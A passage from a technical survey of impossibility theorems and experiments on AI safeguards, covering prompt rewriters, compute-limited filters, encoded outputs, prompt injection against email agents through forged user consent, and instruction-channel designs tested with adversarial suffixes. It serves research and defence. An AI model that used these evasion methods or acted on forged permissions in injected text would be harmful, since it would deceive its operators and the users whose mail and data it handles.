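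The safe prompts form an open set, because a small enough change to a safe prompt keeps its score below τ. This set can't also be closed, because it would then be a separate piece of a connected space. So some sequence of safe prompts approaches a prompt z that isn't safe. The score of z is at least τ because z isn't safe, and at most τ because it is a limit of scores below τ, so f(z) = τ. The rewriter leaves z unchanged, so its score stays at τ and completeness fails.

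Suppose the prompts are points on a line and the danger score of prompt x is x. The rewriter D(x) = min(x, τ) is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and produces no prompt with a score above τ. With τ = 0.5, it keeps 0.3 and changes 0.9 to 0.5. It fails the theorem's standard only because completeness requires scores strictly below τ.

An operator who can't accept a score of exactly 0.5 can use min(x, 0.49), which slightly alters safe prompts that score between 0.49 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues prove a relaxed theorem that covers this case. If a rewriter changes the scores of safe prompts by at most ε, some prompt at the threshold keeps a score of at least τ − ε. Here ε is 0.01, so the theorem requires only a score of at least 0.49, which is easy to accept. Bhatt and colleagues also recommend choosing τ so that behaviour at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

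Putting the prompts on a line makes the rewriter's job easy, because it can move every unsafe prompt back to the edge of the safe region. Suppose instead that the prompts lie on a plane and the unsafe ones form a disc surrounded by safe ones. The rewriter must then leave every point on the disc's boundary fixed. Brouwer's no-retraction theorem, from topology, implies that the rewrites cover the whole disc, much as a rubber sheet pinned around a hoop covers every point inside it however one stretches the sheet. Some prompt must therefore be rewritten as the most dangerous prompt in the disc. Bhatt and colleagues don't make this argument, but it gives a much worse failure than a score of exactly τ. It still depends on continuity, so a rewriter can avoid the problem by replacing every unsafe prompt with the same harmless one.

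### The steepness condition

Bhatt and colleagues have another theorem, which shows when a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. Suppose the rewriter stretches distances by a factor of at most K. Let ℓ be the largest change in score per unit of distance along the moves that the rewriter makes. The rewriter leaves z where it is, so it sends a prompt at distance r from z to a point at most Kr from z. The prompt therefore moves by at most (K + 1)r, and its score falls by at most ℓ(K + 1)r. If the score was above τ by more than that, the prompt is still unsafe. Such prompts exist near z whenever the slope G of the score at z satisfies

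G > ℓ(K + 1).

For min(x, τ) on the line, G, ℓ and K are all 1, so the condition fails because 1 is not greater than 2. More generally, the condition can't hold if some of the rewriter's moves lower the score at the steepest rate found anywhere, because ℓ is then at least as large as G. Bhatt and colleagues point this out themselves.

So the condition holds only for rewriters whose moves reduce danger slowly. That makes the theorem nearly circular, because ℓ describes the rewriter as much as the model. The theorem would be a serious limit if something forced ℓ to be small. This could happen if a rewriter had to preserve the meaning of each request and danger hardly varied among prompts with the same meaning, but nobody has shown that this is the case.

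The experiments don't show it either. Bhatt and colleagues placed prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid according to two features of their wording and scored the model's behaviour. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. Their main test used a "rewriter" that changes nothing, so all 66 cells necessarily stayed unsafe. They then simulated rewriters that could move a prompt by a limited number of cells. With a limit of one cell, 55 cells stayed unsafe. That number fell to 29 with a limit of three, 3 with a limit of five, and none with a limit of eight.

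Of the rewriters that moved any prompts, only one met the steepness condition. Bhatt and colleagues had designed it to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which danger falls fastest. The theorem correctly predicted that 3 particular cells would stay unsafe, and 65 others did too. In these data, a rewriter that could move prompts far enough removed all the danger. But the moves were only on the grid, and a jump of eight cells might make a real request unrecognizable.

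### Prompts made of text

Text doesn't form a connected space, because no string of characters lies halfway between two neighbouring strings. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always extend the scores on a finite set of prompts to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem applies. But the prompt at the threshold may then be one of the added points, which don't correspond to any text.

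They also prove a discrete version that needs no continuity. Suppose a rewriter D on a finite set of prompts leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe. For any unsafe prompt u, D(u) is safe, so D(D(u)) = D(u). D therefore merges two different prompts, u and D(u), into the same rewrite. It follows that a rewriter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and never merges prompts leaves every unsafe prompt unsafe.

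This is true but harmless, since an operator who replaces every harmful request with "Bonjour" wants to merge them. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the defence works by merging requests. In practice, this mainly means that the operator has to log attacks before the rewriter runs, because afterwards they are indistinguishable to the model from ordinary prompts.

Their list of what the theorems don't cover includes safety training, changes to a model's architecture, blocklists and classifiers with sharp cut-offs, output filters, combinations of several defences, human review, thresholds that adapt, and systems that may reject a prompt. These make up most of what operators use. Training can also remove the theorem's premise. GPT-5-Mini's highest danger score was 0.50, equal to the threshold in that test, so there were no unsafe prompts for a rewriter to fix.

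### Filters much cheaper than the model

The trilemma does not apply to a prompt filter that only accepts or rejects prompts, but such a filter may not have enough computing power to recognise a harmful one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that this can happen in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). A conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, followed in 2026.

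The filter in this setting may learn from the model's answers to test prompts, but it can't see the model's weights. It must also accept ordinary prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that rejects everything. The ordinary prompts must be too varied to list.

The theorem assumes that two cryptographic tools exist, time-lock puzzles and one-way functions. Time-lock puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. The best-known candidate requires repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that nobody can shorten this calculation much without knowing the primes. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

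Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that for any suitable source of ordinary prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that any filter much faster than the model fails to reliably tell the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones. Recognizing the harm requires a calculation that the model has time to do but the filter doesn't. Such a filter must therefore let most of the harmful prompts through or reject most of the ordinary ones.

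The required gap depends on an unspecified number ε between 0 and 1. If the model takes about t steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε. Suppose t is 10^12, and ignore constant factors. With ε = ½, the theorem applies only if the filter uses less than a millionth of the model's computation. With ε = 0.9, the limit is about 6%. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than leading chatbots, but without a value for ε the theorem can't show that it is too small. Their conclusion that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability is therefore stronger than what they prove.

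The theorem also proves only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues constructed it for the proof and concede that its behaviour may look contrived. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader than this result. But an outside auditor who can't inspect a company's model would want a filter that works on any model, and the existence of even one such model rules out a filter of that kind that uses little compute.

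The model constructed in the proof recovers a hidden request and then replies almost exactly as an underlying model would reply to the same request in plain words. If the underlying model refuses the plain request, the constructed model refuses the hidden one, so hiding a request doesn't make the model misjudge it. The theorem therefore fits well with the slogan in the 2025 title, that intelligence and judgment belong together, but it gives no reason to think that a model with both must be easy to override.

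Real models sometimes recover a disguised harmful request and then answer it. According to Ball and colleagues, later researchers found this in several commercial chatbots, even though the companies had trained them to refuse such requests. Better training might fix this, and Ball and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule that out.

Their experiments tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of the plain prompts and between 66% and 88% of the disguised ones, depending on the disguise. ShieldGemma missed 79% of the plain prompts and between 78% and 92% of the disguised ones. The increases are consistent with the theory, but the high rates on plain prompts are not evidence for it, because those prompts required no decoding. In one test of replies, the filter had 8 billion parameters and the model only 3 billion, so the failures there can't be due to the filter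 using much less compute than the model.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that edit prompts, provided a watermark hidden in the text could survive the same edits. They also prove an impossibility result for output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. This result requires that recognising the harm take more computation than the filter has, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later. They acknowledge that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise in the reply. The French rule is an example, because a dictionary check can detect violations.

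### Replies in code

In the earlier example of a customer's record spelled out in French words, the output filter failed because it didn't know the user's code. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) generalize this failure in *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user can reverse. They also count a coded text as forbidden if the user can decode it into a forbidden text.

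Suppose the operator permits "bonjour" and forbids a customer's record. In some code, "bonjour" stands for that record, and the filter can't rule out that the user knows the code. By the definition, "bonjour" is then forbidden too. The same argument works for every other permitted reply, so the operator must forbid all replies or permit all of them.

This conclusion assumes that a code is in use whenever one is possible. "Bonjour" reveals something about a record only if the model chose the word because of what the record contains, and a filter that saw the user's request could often tell whether it did. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the all-or-nothing result doesn't apply to filters that consider both inputs and outputs. They add that such filters could still miss a user who asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and knows how to combine them afterwards.

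The theorem assumes that the model can follow codes, so it does link ability to exposure. But this assumption concerns only how a reply is encoded once its content is set. If the model refuses a request for the record, encoding the refusal reveals nothing about the record. So a model could follow every code users invent and still keep the record private.

The codes in this theorem also need a secret that the user and the model share and the filter lacks. Ball and colleagues need no such secret in their main theorem, because the request takes too long for the filter to recover.

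### Proofs from logic

Glukhov and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to show that no filter can correctly judge every program by its behaviour. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce every finite string, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. When no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

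Infinitely many mistakes may still be very rare, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error. They also show that an operator can often enforce a rule exactly by monitoring a program as it runs and stopping it before it takes a forbidden action, as the checked interpreter does with its replies.

A time limit removes the undecidability, but judging a program may still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must judge programs written by an AI agent before they run. With a limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can judge every program correctly, but for some programs it needs nearly all T steps. This result resembles the gap between filter and model in Ball and colleagues' theorem, but it doesn't need the cryptographic assumptions. In simulations with 2.2 million random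 programs, the hard cases were not typical, and an adversary would have to construct them.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, goes much further and claims that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. For any checker, Vassilev finds a true statement that the checker can't verify, namely that every program that outputs a particular harmful prompt is longer than some number n. A filter can block the prompt without knowing this, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, although it would make the model unusable.

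NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, repeats the claim in its June 2026 announcement of the proof. It advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating defences and planning for quick recovery, which is sensible whether or not the proof is correct.

### Ability and exposure

Of these results, Ball and colleagues' theorem comes closest to linking a model's ability with its exposure. If an operator upgrades the model but keeps a filter that takes c steps, the theorem begins to apply once the model can spend much more than c^(1/ε) steps on a prompt. For a filter that takes a million steps and ε = ½, c^(1/ε) is 10^12. A more capable model can decode, and so act on, more prompts that the filter can't decode.

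This result still fails the test for a tradeoff theorem about general in-context learning, because the model in the proof has a built-in decoding procedure and learns nothing from examples, so its A could be zero. The link is more plausible in real models, because following an unfamiliar code explained in the prompt is a kind of in-context learning. Larger models also worked out the invented speaker labels in many-example prompts better than small ones did. But the exposure grows only while the filter stays the same. An operator could use a filter as capable as the model, at considerable cost, or let a monitor read the model's internal states after the model has decoded the request, which the theorem doesn't cover.

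The trilemma has no term for learning. Its utility condition preserves in-context learning, because a rewriter that leaves safe prompts unchanged doesn't change what the model learns from them. Glukhov and colleagues do assume that the model can follow codes, but a model either meets that assumption or doesn't, so their theorem can't show that exposure rises as learning improves.

None of the theorems passes the test about instructions either, because they divide prompts or replies into harmful and harmless and don't represent an operator's rule that outranks a user's text. A prompt with twenty English pairs is harmless, and is a problem only when the system instructions require French. A filter could read those instructions along with the prompt, but the proofs don't depend on it doing so.

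The two results differ most in which models they cover. The trilemma holds for every model whose danger score is continuous on a connected space, which excludes models that accept only text. Ball and colleagues' assumptions are easier to accept, but their main theorem guarantees only that at least one bad model exists for each source of ordinary prompts. Neither result limits a model that evaluates the whole request itself, although other proofs address what such a model can do when instructions and data share one input.

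## Proofs that start from instructions and data sharing one input

A model that evaluates a whole request itself may still lack the information to judge it. Suppose an operator tells an email assistant to send mail only with the user's agreement, and the sender of an incoming email writes that the user agreed last week to let the assistant confirm a booking. The assistant should confirm if this is true, but confirming is an instruction override if an attacker made it up. The true and false emails can be identical word for word, and the model reads either one in the same stream of tokens as its instructions.

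### The two-case inequality

In legitimate cases the model should do what the context asks, and in adversarial cases it shouldn't. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in a legitimate case and Q(x) its probability in an adversarial one. The total variation distance between the two distributions, TV, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. It equals 1 minus their overlap:

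TV = 1 − Σ min(P(x), Q(x)).

Let a(x) be the probability that the model follows the context when it reads x. Its error rate in legitimate cases is e = Σ P(x)(1 − a(x)), and its error rate in adversarial cases is V = Σ Q(x)a(x). For each input, P(x)(1 − a(x)) + Q(x)a(x) is a weighted average of P(x) and Q(x), so it is at least as large as the smaller of the two. Adding this up over all inputs gives

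e + V ≥ 1 − TV.

Suppose the assistant can search the user's sent mail, and the emails that mention an agreement fall into three kinds.

| What the assistant finds | Share of legitimate cases | Share of adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|
| The user's sent mail confirms the agreement | 60% | 0% |
| Only the sender mentions an agreement | 40% | 40% |
| The user's sent mail contradicts the agreement | 0% | 60% |

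The overlap is 40%, so TV = 0.6 and the two error rates sum to at least 40%. A model that is wrong in 5% of legitimate cases is therefore wrong in at least 35% of adversarial ones. It can reach this limit by following every email of the first kind, seven eighths of the second and none of the third. It then wrongly ignores 5% of legitimate cases (an eighth of 40%) and wrongly follows 35% of adversarial ones (seven eighths of 40%).

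The proof holds for any function a(x), so no design, size or training method avoids the bound, which is a standard result in statistics. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) apply it to assistants that remember a user's preferences, where a sentence that contradicts an old preference may be a real change of mind or a claim planted by an attacker. They also point out that the attacker chooses Q and the defender must choose a(x) without knowing Q, so the worst case may be worse than the bound.

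### Where learning enters the bound

Write u = 1 − e for the share of legitimate cases in which the model follows the context. The inequality becomes

V ≥ u − TV.

The right-hand side increases with u and is positive when u exceeds TV. This is a true tradeoff that holds for every model, without counting successful attacks as learning.

But u covers only the contexts that an attacker has a reason to imitate. Suppose these make up a share q of everything the model could legitimately learn from context, and let A be its success rate over all of it. The failures among the imitable contexts alone cost q(1 − u), so 1 − A is at least that large, and

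V ≥ 1 − TV − (1 − A)/q.

With TV = 0.6 and q = 1%, the minimum override rate is zero for every A up to 99.6%, then rises to 40% as A goes from 99.6% to 100%. The formula resembles the circular bound in which A counted overrides as successes, but here A counts only successes that the operator would want.

The similarity between the two kinds of context therefore determines the size of the conflict, and skill at learning from examples doesn't change that. Reading more of the context can help, though. Hossain and colleagues prove that additional history never lowers TV against a fixed attacker. In the table, an assistant that couldn't search the sent mail would see the same thing in every case, so TV would be 0 and the two error rates would sum to at least 100%.

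The model can also avoid the bound by asking the user, whose answer adds information that the input doesn't contain. If the two cases are equally common and TV = 0.6, the lowest possible error rate without asking is 20%. If the user's answers are wrong 3% of the time, another theorem by Hossain and colleagues implies that asking is worthwhile in this example as long as the penalty for asking is less than 17% of the penalty for a mistake.

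### Measured tradeoffs that the inequality doesn't force

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, found what looks like the same conflict in 48 configurations of models and defences. They planted questions in texts that the model had to translate, edit or search for names. The model could process a question like the rest of the text, leave it out, or break its instructions by answering it. Security is the share of questions the model didn't answer, and fidelity is the share it didn't leave out.

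No configuration scored high on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but only 47.8% security. Two Llama models trained to ignore instructions in data reached 99.3% security, with fidelity of 71.0% and 73.9%.

The two-case inequality doesn't require models to omit planted questions. A model should include a planted question in a translation but not let it steer a summary, and it can easily tell these cases apart because the trusted instruction specifies the task. Hermon and colleagues then trained one of the secure models to prefer processing the question to omitting it. On editing, a task held out of this training, omissions fell from 53.5% to 16.8% and the rate of answering the question fell from 1.1% to 0.7%, so the earlier models were far from a mathematical limit.

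Hossain and colleagues report a similar gain. A rule based only on provenance accepted 74.1% of genuine preference changes, and 20.0% of attacks on it succeeded. Their own system accepted substantially more genuine changes, 83.5%, and 11.5% of attacks succeeded. An attacker who adapted to the system raised that rate to 24.7%, which erased its security advantage.

For inputs that really are ambiguous, the best choice depends on what each error costs. Hermon and colleagues show that a system which must either keep or drop a suspicious passage should drop it if the probability of an attack exceeds

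C_fid/(C_fid + C_sec),

where C_fid is the cost of losing a harmless passage and C_sec the cost of a successful attack. If the attack costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 1%. A translation service for novels could set it far higher.

### Whether a shared embedding forces a failure

The inequality applies to a whole input, while Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) start from how a model represents text. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, they argue that prompt injection, in which untrusted text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, cannot be perfectly prevented when instructions and data share an embedding. An embedding is the vector that a model looks up for each token, so the word "write" gets the same vector in a system instruction as in a web page.

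They define a security property called semantic-faithful control. Decisions such as whether to refuse, use a tool or save something to memory may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how its author encoded it. If a model refuses a request in plain words, it must also refuse the same request however it is encoded. This differs from resisting instruction override, because a model that obeyed every instruction in every web page, however phrased, would satisfy the property, and so would one that refused everything.

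Their theorem on provenance concerns a model that must tell from a representation alone whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. They also compared the token frequencies of published system prompts and 50,000 user messages. With Mistral's vocabulary, the overlap (1 − TV) was 0.547, so anyone judging the source of a single token without its context would be wrong at least 27% of the time.

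A real model's input includes the token's position and the markers around it. Pant and colleagues reply that position shows only where text is, and that users can forge markers. But users can't forge special markers if the host strips them from users' input.

The more important representations are the model's internal states, which combine each token with its surroundings. For these states, Pant and colleagues assume but do not prove that trusted and untrusted text overlap. Without that assumption, TV could be 1 and the lowest possible error could be zero.

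They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a distance called maximum mean discrepancy to compare the average internal states for 300 system prompts and 300 user messages. The distance was 0.61 at the start of the network, peaked at 0.91 in layer 8 and fell to 0.76 by layer 31. They interpret this as substantial overlap, but the measure can't show overlap, because two sets of points that lie close together without touching have a small discrepancy and a TV of 1.

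Their theorem on control paths is better supported. In an attention layer, the state from which the model decides what to do is a sum of contributions from trusted and untrusted positions. Untrusted positions influence that state whenever they get some attention, as they do in practically any assistant that can answer a question about a document. But this influence needn't change the decision. If the system instructions contribute 10 units toward refusing and untrusted text can contribute at most 2 against, the model always refuses. The theorem doesn't rule out this case, because it sets no minimum on the size of the untrusted contribution.

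The last step concerns training. A request has an unlimited number of possible encodings, but developers can train and test on only finitely many, and correct behaviour on those doesn't logically imply correct behaviour on the rest. Similarly, no finite list of correct sums proves that a pocket calculator will get the next one right, yet it may never make a mistake. Pant and colleagues' lemma states only that training can't guarantee the property. But the proof of their main theorem concludes that the property "fails on the pair" of a tested and an untested encoding, which doesn't follow.

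A small model shows why it doesn't follow. Suppose the operator's instructions begin with the token "allow" or "deny". The model uses position to copy that token's value into one entry of its internal state, and later tokens contribute nothing to that entry. The model may send mail only if the entry is positive. All tokens share one embedding, and untrusted text still affects the other entries and therefore the wording of the reply, but no encoding of that text can change the permission. One of the paper's other assumptions would exclude this model, but Pant and colleagues state that their main theorem doesn't need that assumption.

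They do establish that testing alone can't certify a model of this kind. That is a good reason to want protection outside the model, but it puts no positive lower bound on V for any particular model. The theorem also has no term for A.

To test real behaviour, Pant and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B the system instructions of a financial service, with strict rules about what to refuse, and tried five well-known kinds of attack. Both models refused all five, so no override occurred. The replies changed in length, framing and cautionary remarks, which Pant and colleagues present as evidence that untrusted text reaches the model's control decisions, though they concede that the decision to refuse never changed. The attacks also added new meaning to the input, so a more cautious reply may have been a sensible reaction to a suspicious request.

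Pant and colleagues cite earlier work that gives better evidence of real failures. In that work, adversarial suffixes turned refusals into compliance on several trained models. This shows that those models lack semantic-faithful control, but not that every model with a shared embedding must lack it.

### When a false claim looks like a true one

A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide which claims to believe. The email about the booking contains no instruction to the assistant, only a claim that the user agreed. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases its argument on such claims. It studies agents, which are models that act through tools, such as by sending mail or making payments.

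Their framework is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information and the condition under which it is shared. A doctor follows the norms of medicine when sending a patient's test results to a specialist, but breaks them when sending the results to the patient's employer. For an email assistant, the condition might be that the user has consented.

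Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can always supply a false value for one of these features that would make the action appropriate if it were true. An attacker can also influence the agent's judgement without changing the features, for example by claiming that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today. An agent that believes such claims will sometimes serve the attacker, but one with stricter norms will reject some claims that are true.

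They call this an impossibility argument and prove a formal version in an appendix. It considers two situations in which the agent observes the same things, including its history and the results of any checks. An action is right in one situation, but in the other an attacker has only made it look right. The agent takes the action with the same probability p in both. Its error rates are therefore p in the attack and 1 − p in the legitimate case, which sum to 1. This is the two-case inequality with TV = 0.

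The theorem is correct, but it applies only if such a pair exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that one may not exist in every deployment. A trusted check that reveals whether the action is appropriate would separate the two situations. A corollary extends the result to every available check, but it assumes that each one leaves at least one indistinguishable pair. They defend this assumption by arguing that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts and each check covers only some of them. The assumption is plausible for an agent that browses the web and handles money, but much less plausible for one that can only book meeting rooms. The theorem also doesn't depend on how often a pair occurs, so one that occurs once in a million conversations is enough.

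In their main experiment, the user asked an email assistant only for a summary or similar task, and an attacking model wrote emails to try to make the assistant send a reply. The attacking model could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three runs. It succeeded in 145 of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while emails without this revision had succeeded less than 1% of the time. Most of the successful emails contained a forged message from the user that appeared to grant permission. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

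The theorem doesn't explain these high rates. The user had directly asked for a summary, and the forged permission arrived in somebody else's email. An assistant that sent mail only at the user's direct request would have resisted every attack. It would have failed only where the user really had given permission in an earlier email thread, and searching the sent mail could often have shown whether they had. The assistant could also have asked the user before sending, but the experiment's system instructions told it not to.

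When the attacking model had to rely on persuasion and was not allowed to forge consent, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but some of those emails broke the restriction by claiming that the user had agreed.

Two more experiments had no attacker. In 300 scenarios, the user delegated a kind of task in casual language, and the agent later received a request outside that scope. Some agents first saw a history of up to ten legitimate requests.

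| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | Out-of-scope requests carried out, with history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents carried out legitimate requests at about the same rate either way, between 91.6% and 95.0%. Learning from context what the user had meant to delegate reduced one kind of mistake without increasing the other. This is the opposite of the suspected tradeoff, although an attacker who could write part of the history might use the same ability against the user.

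The other experiment put an authorised request, such as updating a tracker, and an unauthorised one, such as writing to an outside contact, in the same email thread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outside contact in 6% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two, without any change to the models.

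*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a later paper on agents that operate a web browser, summarises the argument without disputing it. It proposes a check by the service that receives the agent's request. This kind of added verification could separate a legitimate case from an adversarial one.

### When provenance marks help

A provenance mark records who wrote each part of the input. If the right response depends only on authorship and the attacker can't forge the mark, legitimate and adversarial inputs are never identical. TV is then 1, and the inequality allows both error rates to be zero. The French rule is such a case, because it carries the operator's mark, the twenty English pairs carry the user's, and the operator outranks the user. A mark would also expose the message forged to look like the user's, because it would show that the text came from an incoming email. The model still has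 to act on the mark, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Marks help even if they cover only some legitimate cases. Suppose 90% of genuine permissions carry a mark that nobody can forge, and the other 10% look just like an attacker's claims, so TV is 0.9. An assistant that ignores every unmarked claim never falls for the attack but fails 10% of genuine users. To cut those failures to 5%, it would have to accept half of all unmarked claims, and half of the attacks would succeed. The inequality alone implies only that at least 5% of attacks would succeed.

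Marks help much less when a trusted user asks the model to follow a document. If the user says "do everything on my to-do list" and the list is on a shared page, a task added by an attacker may carry the same mark as the genuine ones. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences and found that attacks succeeded much more often on tasks like this, where the user names no action and defers to the content.

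A rule that the model must ignore every instruction in outside text would stop those attacks, but it would also stop the model from completing the to-do list. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *AgentDyn*, using 60 tasks that each include at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Filters that couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones reduced the share of completed tasks to nearly zero. Earlier tests didn't reveal this problem because their documents rarely contained instructions worth following.

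Marking the source of text in more detail can recover part of the loss. If the shared page recorded who wrote each line, the assistant could carry out the user's tasks and ask about the others. Similarly, a login request written by the shop deserves more trust than one in a customer's review.

A mark that correctly shows text came from the user can still be misleading, because the user may not have written it. Hossain and colleagues include attacks in which someone plants a claim in a document and the user later pastes the passage into the conversation. These made up 50.7% of the successful attacks on their system. Tracking text through copying and pasting could catch some of them, but not those in which the user reads a false claim, believes it and repeats it in their own words.

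A mark also can't separate two people with the same authority. Suppose one customer is learning English, a case the French rule overlooked, and another only pretends to be. Both write with the user's mark, and they can send the same message. If the assistant can't check which of them is really learning English, it has to treat them alike, however well or badly it learns from the twenty pairs.

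## Designs that give instructions their own channel

A provenance mark helps only if the model acts on it, and in most chat models the mark is a few tokens in the same stream as all other text. Some newer designs deliver the operator's instructions through a separate channel that nobody can write to by adding text. These designs are possible counterexamples to the tradeoff. If one of them learns freely from context while its instructions cannot be overridden, no tradeoff theorem can cover models of that kind.

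### A feature that text cannot set

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, start from the same mixture as the Bayesian account. Let f be a feature of the upcoming text, such as its language. An ordinary model has to infer f from the text so far, so its prediction is

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, f) × p(f | text).

The last factor depends only on the text, so whoever writes the text controls it. In the earlier calculation, nine English pairs raised the probability of English to 95%, and the model would then reply in English 95% of the time.

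If the operator supplies f directly, the model predicts p(next word | text, f), and the factor p(f | text) drops out. Suppose f is "French" and the model has learned that replies are never in English when f has that value. Then no number of English pairs in the text can make it reply in English.

The pairs can still teach the model other things. Let g be a second hidden feature, the length of the reply, which the model infers from the text as before:

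p(next word | text, f) = Σ p(next word | text, f, g) × p(g | text, f).

If language and length are independent, fixing f doesn't affect the odds on g. Suppose short replies start at odds of 1 to 1,000, and each pair is three times as likely if replies are short. The model then switches to short replies at the seventh pair, just as it would without the channel, and writes them in French. For this ideal model, V is zero for the French rule, and A is unchanged for any task that doesn't depend on the language.

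A model can therefore learn from text without letting that text control everything it does. A tradeoff theorem would have to exclude models with a separate instruction channel, or show that real networks can't learn to use one properly.

### How the Mancelle models work

Castillo and colleagues trained two models of this kind from scratch, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M. Each has a decoder and an encoder with the same number of layers. The decoder reads and writes text like an ordinary language model. The encoder reads a short list of features that the next stretch of text should or should not have. Every decoder layer can attend to the encoder's output, but the encoder can't attend to the decoder, so no text the decoder reads or writes can change how the encoder represents the list.

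The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. Castillo and colleagues cut their training documents into segments of roughly 256 tokens and ran each one through a Gemma 3 model to see which features the segment activated. They discarded unreliable features and grouped similar ones, which left Mancelle-3B with 844 units. For each segment, the encoder receives up to 48 units that are active in it and up to 48 that are mostly inactive.

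During training, the list always describes the text that follows, so it is reliable even when the earlier text is misleading. Castillo and colleagues deliberately created such cases by swapping in a continuation from elsewhere at 15% of the boundaries between segments. At those boundaries, the model could predict what came next only by reading the list.

In the Bayesian account, an instruction can withstand any number of examples if it never appears before a reply that breaks it. Ordinary text doesn't meet this condition, but the lists do, apart from autoencoder errors, because the researchers compute each list from the segment it describes.

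### What the channel adds

Castillo and colleagues also prove why training teaches the decoder to use the list. Let C be the text so far, Y the next segment and F the list. A decoder that ignores F can't reduce its average loss on a segment below H(Y|C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. A decoder that uses F can get down to H(Y|C,F). The difference is

H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F) = I(Y;F|C),

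the information that F gives about Y beyond what C already gives.

If the text so far leaves French and English equally likely, a list that specifies the language provides one bit of information per segment. If the text already makes English 95% likely, the list provides only 0.29 bits on average. The training signal for learning to read the list is therefore weaker when the context already predicts the language well, which is why Castillo and colleagues swapped continuations.

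The theorem concerns average training loss and doesn't bound V. A combination of text and list that never occurs in training adds nothing to that loss, so the theorem doesn't constrain the model's reply to it. An attacker can write such text. Swapped continuations expose the model to many more combinations, but they can't cover them all.

The text can also affect the channel indirectly. Without steering, the model predicts the list for the next segment from the text so far. An operator steers it by blending this prediction with a fixed list for the desired concept. At full strength only the fixed list remains, but at lower strengths the text still influences the blend. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect the attack to require access to the model's internals.

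The predicted list also has an advantage, because it preserves the inference from text that the Bayesian account identifies with in-context learning and lets the operator overrule the result.

### Attacks on the Mancelle models

To test the channel, Castillo and colleagues steered models toward concepts such as rental services while the models answered unrelated questions. A judge model scored how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Attackers added a suffix to the question to remove the concept from the reply. One attack searched for suffixes in ordinary language, and another optimised four "soft" tokens, vectors that needn't correspond to any word.

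| Model and method | Concept score kept after text search | Concept score kept after soft-token attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, fixed list in the channel | 92% | 81–91% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow a concept named in the prompt | 85% | 33–42% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow a list of units in the prompt | 73% | 33–42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, concept named in the prompt | 26% | about half or less |
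| SmolLM3-3B, concept named in the prompt | 19% | about half or less |

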